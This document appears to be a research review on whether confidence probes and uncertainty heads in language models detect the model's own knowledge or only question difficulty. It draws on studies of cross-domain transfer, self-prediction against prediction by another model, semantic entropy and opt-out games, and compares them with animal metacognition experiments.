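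Random relabelling, by contrast, need not preserve any block's total. One version, which *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (2024) describes as a way to protect people's data, flips each label with a fixed probability. If an engineer flips each label with probability 0.25, an answer type with accuracy *r* gets a label of 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.5*r*, which halves the original difference between types. Flipping each label with probability 0.5 removes the difference entirely.

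Shuffling the labels across the whole training set destroys almost as much information. It preserves only the total number of correct answers, which gives the model's overall accuracy. For Gnosis, the training set would become a single bag of about 68,000 answers.

The table below shows the average label under each procedure for answers to the arithmetic questions and to each of the two groups of date questions from before. A head minimising cross-entropy would learn to output these averages if it could tell the three kinds of answer apart.

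| Treatment of the labels | Arithmetic | Easier dates | Harder dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled within random blocks of four | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Shuffled within blocks of four on one topic | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| One label in four flipped at random | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled across the whole training set | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Shuffling within random blocks shrinks every difference by the same factor, so it doesn't make the head rely less on topic. It makes all the cues harder to learn, and noise would probably hide a faint sign of recall before it hid an obvious difference between topics.

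Shuffling labels within single-topic blocks would be worse, because it would preserve the confound and remove most of the information an engineer might hope the head was using. Every label in an arithmetic block comes from an arithmetic answer, so the averages stay at 0.90 for arithmetic and 0.40 for dates, but the difference between easier and harder dates shrinks from 0.60 to 0.15.

She could remove the topic cue by choosing training answers so that half were right in every topic. A head that used only the topic would then output 0.5 for every answer, and training would favour any other cue that predicted whether an answer was right. She would have to recalibrate the head afterwards, since real questions would not be balanced. She could balance only the categories she had thought of, however, and Seo and colleagues found that the question alone still predicted some of LLaMA's errors after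 they had controlled for its topic and format.

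## Which tests show what an AI uncertainty signal is tracking?

The most informative tests compare a signal from inside a model with an outsider's predictions about the same answers. On factual questions, the inside signal has a small advantage, which suggests that it partly reflects whether the model has recalled the answer. On maths and logic problems, researchers have found little or no advantage. An uncertainty head therefore seems to detect, in large part, how hard a question is for language models in general.

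Researchers have also tested heads on new subject areas, measured uncertainty without correctness labels, and let models decline questions. Each of these tests has a counterpart in the animal experiments.

### Does a head still work on new subjects?

Testing a head on new subjects resembles moving the monkeys from density tasks to line and ellipse tasks. A head that has only learned that a model gets dates wrong should be useless on questions about films. In one respect this test is better controlled than the monkeys', because the head stays frozen and gets no feedback on the new subject, so it cannot learn that subject during the test. But the language model had already been trained on text about films, whereas ellipses were new to the monkeys.

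Shelmanov and colleagues trained a head on biographies written by Mistral 7B, a small open model, and tested it on seven other subjects. They measured performance with PR-AUC, which approaches 1 as a head finds more of the unsupported claims with fewer false alarms. Random guessing gets a score roughly equal to the share of claims that are unsupported.

| Subject | Guessing | Best method without correctness labels | Head trained on biographies |
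|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

So the head had learned more than which people Mistral gets wrong. But it reads finished text, and all the topics called for long descriptions of famous things. Exact dates and prize counts are probably wrong more often than general statements in all of them. A head that flagged specific-looking claims would therefore also work on films without detecting any uncertainty, much as a monkey could apply a rule about boxes of intermediate density to a new range of densities.

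Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, avoided this problem by reading a model's activations after the question but before the answer. They trained a probe, which is a very simple head, on trivia questions to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They averaged the activations that came before right answers and those that came before wrong ones, then scored each new question by how far its activations lay towards the "right" average. They compared the probe with an "assessor", which made the same prediction from a separate text model's representation of the question.

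| Test questions | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, assessor | Mistral 7B, probe | Mistral 7B, assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (as in training) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Birth years | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Maths word problems | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

(The scores are AUROCs, so guessing gives 0.5.)

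The assessor beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe won 17 of 18 comparisons on the three new factual subjects. Apparently, the assessor had learned which kinds of trivia questions the models get wrong, while the probe picked up a more general signal.

The probe may be tracking successful recall, but it may also be tracking how famous the subject is. Among Mistral's correct birth years, the probe gave its highest scores to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Language models usually answer questions about famous people correctly, and an outsider can tell that Darwin is famous without looking inside Mistral. A fame signal would carry over from trivia to cities and birth years but would not help with word problems, so fame fits the results as well as recall does.

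Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", and the probe scored those questions lowest, below even the questions that the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when training the probe, which partly explains the low scores. But it doesn't explain why these questions scored lower than those with other wrong answers, so the probe's signal seems related to whether a model declines to answer.

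### Why do some probes fail to transfer?

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much worse transfer. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets. On a fourth set, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. A score of 0.18 means that whatever marked a right answer in TruthfulQA tended to mark a wrong one in HaluEval, not just that the probes found no signal.

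The variety of the training questions probably explains much of the difference. Trivia covers many subjects, so few cues other than those related to knowing the answer work across all of it. Training on three sets together raised transfer by 23 to 42 percentage points for three of the models in *The Confidence Manifold*. Moreno Cencerrado's group found that probes trained on narrow sets often failed on other sets. The number of questions seems to matter less, since 160 trivia questions were enough to train a fairly good probe.

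How well a probe transfers to new questions also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much better probes did than always guessing the more common outcome. On new question sets, Llama's probes kept about four fifths of that advantage, while Gemma's and Qwen's lost all of it. One suggested reason is that Llama's developers included a stage of training on factuality and refusal, which the reports on the other two models do not describe. This is little more than a guess, because there are only three models and they differ in many ways. If it is right, the signal that transfers best is partly a product of earlier feedback about what the model knows.

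Transfer between kinds of task is also uneven. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), probes trained on one collection of AI-written texts scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in another collection but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, although the training texts included summaries. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors trained in one domain did not work in others. But in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), a probe trained only on code could detect some false statements in ordinary text, though its probabilities were much less accurate there.

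### Can another model predict the answers as well?

If a head uses information private to its model, a head attached to a different model should do worse at predicting the same answers. This resembles Hampton's distinction between private and public signals. A suitable test needs labels that depend on the model. Seo and colleagues criticised the SelfAware dataset because it labels each question as answerable or unanswerable for everyone, so a head could score perfectly with no information about its own model.

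In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size to predict both their own and each other's success on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In one version, the predictor saw only the question.

| Whose success | AUROC when Qwen2.5-72B predicts | AUROC when Llama3-70B predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B's | 0.763 | 0.732 |
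| Llama3-70B's | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted both its own success and Llama's slightly better than Llama did. The two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two predictions of the other model average about 0.743, so any advantage a model has in predicting itself is tiny. Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy instead, where the two models scored 78.2 and 77.6 percent at predicting Llama's success. That comparison is nearly worthless, because Llama gets 78.3 percent of MMLU right and always predicting "correct" would do as well.

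When the predictors also saw Llama's answers, Qwen scored 0.875 and Llama scored 0.788. Qwen could probably answer more of the questions correctly, which let it grade Llama's answers without any insight into Llama's internal workings. Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model on the records of eight models. It predicted the success of its own original version better (0.867) than a copy trained only on that version's record (0.835).

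They concluded that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found the same when they compared probes on complete sets of questions, but suspected the comparison was hiding something. Pairs of their three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions. A probe that perfectly detected whether Llama knew an answer would therefore correctly predict Gemma's success or failure on about 80 percent of those questions, without any access to Gemma.

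Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where one model was right and the other wrong. The probe reading the model's own activations now beat the best outside probe in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but it did not on maths. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a memory.

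This test exaggerates the advantage. A perfect detector of Llama's knowledge would be wrong about Gemma on every question where they disagree, so the test penalises the outside probe for picking up Llama's private signal. This penalty can arise only if models have private signals, so the main conclusion still holds. But the signal is faint: the lead on factual questions was only about 0.015 to 0.034 when a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, joined the outside observers. On trivia questions where the models disagree, the published figures imply that the models' own probes averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57.

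The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions. On ordinary sets of questions, both find that another model predicts a model's success about as well as the model itself. MMLU also mixes recall with reasoning, which would make a private signal that exists only for facts harder to find. Moreno Cencerrado's probe had a much larger lead over its assessor, but that was on new subjects, and the assessor used a text model instead of a comparable language model. A fairer comparison would also test another language model's probe on the new subjects, which might show whether fame explains the lead.

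An outside language model has usually learned from much of the same text as the model it is assessing, so it has some basis for predicting what that model is likely to remember. A human watching a dolphin lacks this shared background.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The cleanest way to control for question difficulty is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the uncertainty signal on its right and wrong answers. A predictor that uses only the question must give every answer the same score.

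*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used this approach with a model called Ouro. It compared a probe that read Ouro's activations before the answer appeared with a simple program that read only the words Ouro had written so far. Across all questions, the probe scored 0.131 higher than the program. Within single questions, the probe scored 0.655 and the program 0.611, but the uncertainty range for the difference (−0.035 to 0.124) includes zero. Ouro may have a private signal, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

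An older result, from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), looks more positive. A probe trained to detect errors was used to choose among 30 answers to the same question. This improved accuracy most on questions where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. But the probe used activations from the completed answer, so it may have been grading that answer. Ouro's probe predicted in advance, which is closer to a monkey deciding whether to take a test.

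A probe that reads the finished answer can also succeed for trivial reasons. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions that followed from a set of premises. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, scored 0.95 to 0.97, while probes on the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.82 to 0.84. The visible features did well because the model's failures were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, so the probes' high scores may not reflect self-knowledge. Before the model answered, simple measures such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt also beat every probe on new sets of problems. As with maths, the difficulty of a logic problem seems to be mostly visible without access to the model's activations.

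### Signals that need no correctness labels

Researchers can also measure uncertainty without telling anyone which answers were right. A common method is to ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and see how widely they scatter. *ShED-HD*, a 2025 paper on detecting false statements, describes the standard measure, semantic entropy. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers falls in group *k*, then

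entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split by meaning into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 2.30.

This goes further than deferred feedback, because there is no feedback. It also separates doubt from error, much as the 2006 monkey's bias did. Entropy calculated from his "S" and "D" responses would have been highest at Bin 9, where they were evenly split, rather than at Bin 13, where he was usually wrong in the same way. This is a weakness of entropy for an engineer who wants to catch errors, because a model that repeats the same misconception ten times has an entropy of 0.

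Sampling many answers is slow, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict from one answer's activations whether the entropy across many samples would be high or low. On unfamiliar kinds of question, these probes detected false answers better than probes trained on correctness labels. One proposed explanation is that correctness probes learn what correct answers look like in a particular dataset, while entropy reflects something less tied to the dataset, such as a failure to find the relevant facts.

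In Shelmanov's study, the head trained on correctness labels beat every label-free method on every subject, which seems to show the opposite, but the two studies compared different methods. Shelmanov's label-free methods used the model's word probabilities directly, without training on examples as the entropy probes did. Shelmanov's head was also a larger network that read attention maps, while the correctness probes in the entropy study were simple and read hidden states. So the results do not show that correctness labels are generally better or worse for transfer.

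Removing the labels does not remove the confound either. If a model's answers to arithmetic questions nearly always agree and its answers about dates vary, a probe can predict entropy from the topic. Developers also often reward models for correct answers before anyone measures entropy, which may change how consistently the models answer. The monkeys are better subjects in this respect, because the experimenters knew more about their reward history.

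### What happens when a model can decline?

Opt-out games come closest to the original dolphin experiment, because the model itself has to use the signal. Ackerman based the Delegate Game in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) on animal research. A model sees 50 earlier questions with its own answers and which ones a teammate got right, but not which ones it got right itself. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximise the team's score. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions when it had to answer them.

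He also controlled for cues that anyone could use, including the subject, the length of the question and, where possible, the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they got right before, but the correlation never exceeded about 0.3. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when he replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities. The cues anyone could use were often as closely related to the choices as the model's own confidence was. Only one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, ever made the team more accurate than its better member would have been alone. More recent models generally did better, and the newest in the study came out in August 2025, so current models may do better still.

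Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, report a stronger effect. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, then asked the same questions again with a fifth option to decline. The model's confidence the first time predicted whether it declined the second time. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its subject or the ease of looking up the answer.

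GPT-4o chose which questions to decline less well than "ten times as large" suggests. It declined 57 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64 to 69 percent. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.90). If it had declined the same number of questions, starting with those it was least confident about, it would probably have been right on more than 90 percent of the rest. Kumaran's group also did not control for how hard the model thought people would find each question, which was one of Ackerman's more important cues.

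Response competition is another possible explanation, as it was for the monkeys, because GPT-4o chose among five numbers, four for answers and one for declining. Ackerman tested for this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and received the question again if it chose to answer. The relationship with confidence weakened but generally remained.

Kumaran and colleagues also added a "low confidence" or "high confidence" pattern to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it processed each question. This is the nearest equivalent to the magnetic pulses used on macaques. The model declined 66.5 percent of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7 percent at the strongest high-confidence setting.

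This shows that the pattern affects declining, but it is less clear that it represents confidence. The experimenters found the pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions where that preference was weak. Part of the pattern may therefore be an inclination to decline, and adding more of that inclination would produce the same result. They attributed two thirds of the effect to probability moving from declining to the four answers, but that is close to saying that the model declined less. A pattern taken from questions with no option to decline would be a better test.

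*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a related experiment on Gemma 4 31B. It used a pattern linked to the model's stated confidence, after removing the part shared with its answer probabilities. Pushing this pattern toward low confidence still made the model decline to answer more often. So a model may have a signal that is not just the strength of its best answer, though the paper's title suggests that it mainly tracks whether the model will commit to an answer.

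In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models how confident they had to be before answering. This resembles changing the stakes for a monkey, and the models declined more as the required confidence rose. But the effect depended heavily on the wording. With the original instructions, Gemma hardly declined until the threshold reached 80 percent, so the experimenters tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. They also left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it had declined only 4 percent of questions when given the option. As with the capuchins, a model that rarely declines might have no useful signal or might just be biased toward answering.

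The comparison between language models and animals is weakest in what each has learned before the test. The monkeys had to discover what "?" was for, but a language model has read many examples of people admitting that they do not know something, and its developers may have trained it to do the same. It can therefore decline questions that a person would find hard without using any signal of its own uncertainty. Ackerman found some evidence of this in several models, which passed more often on questions that asked for a number, even though they were better than average at those. They may have learned from human writing that numbers are hard to remember.
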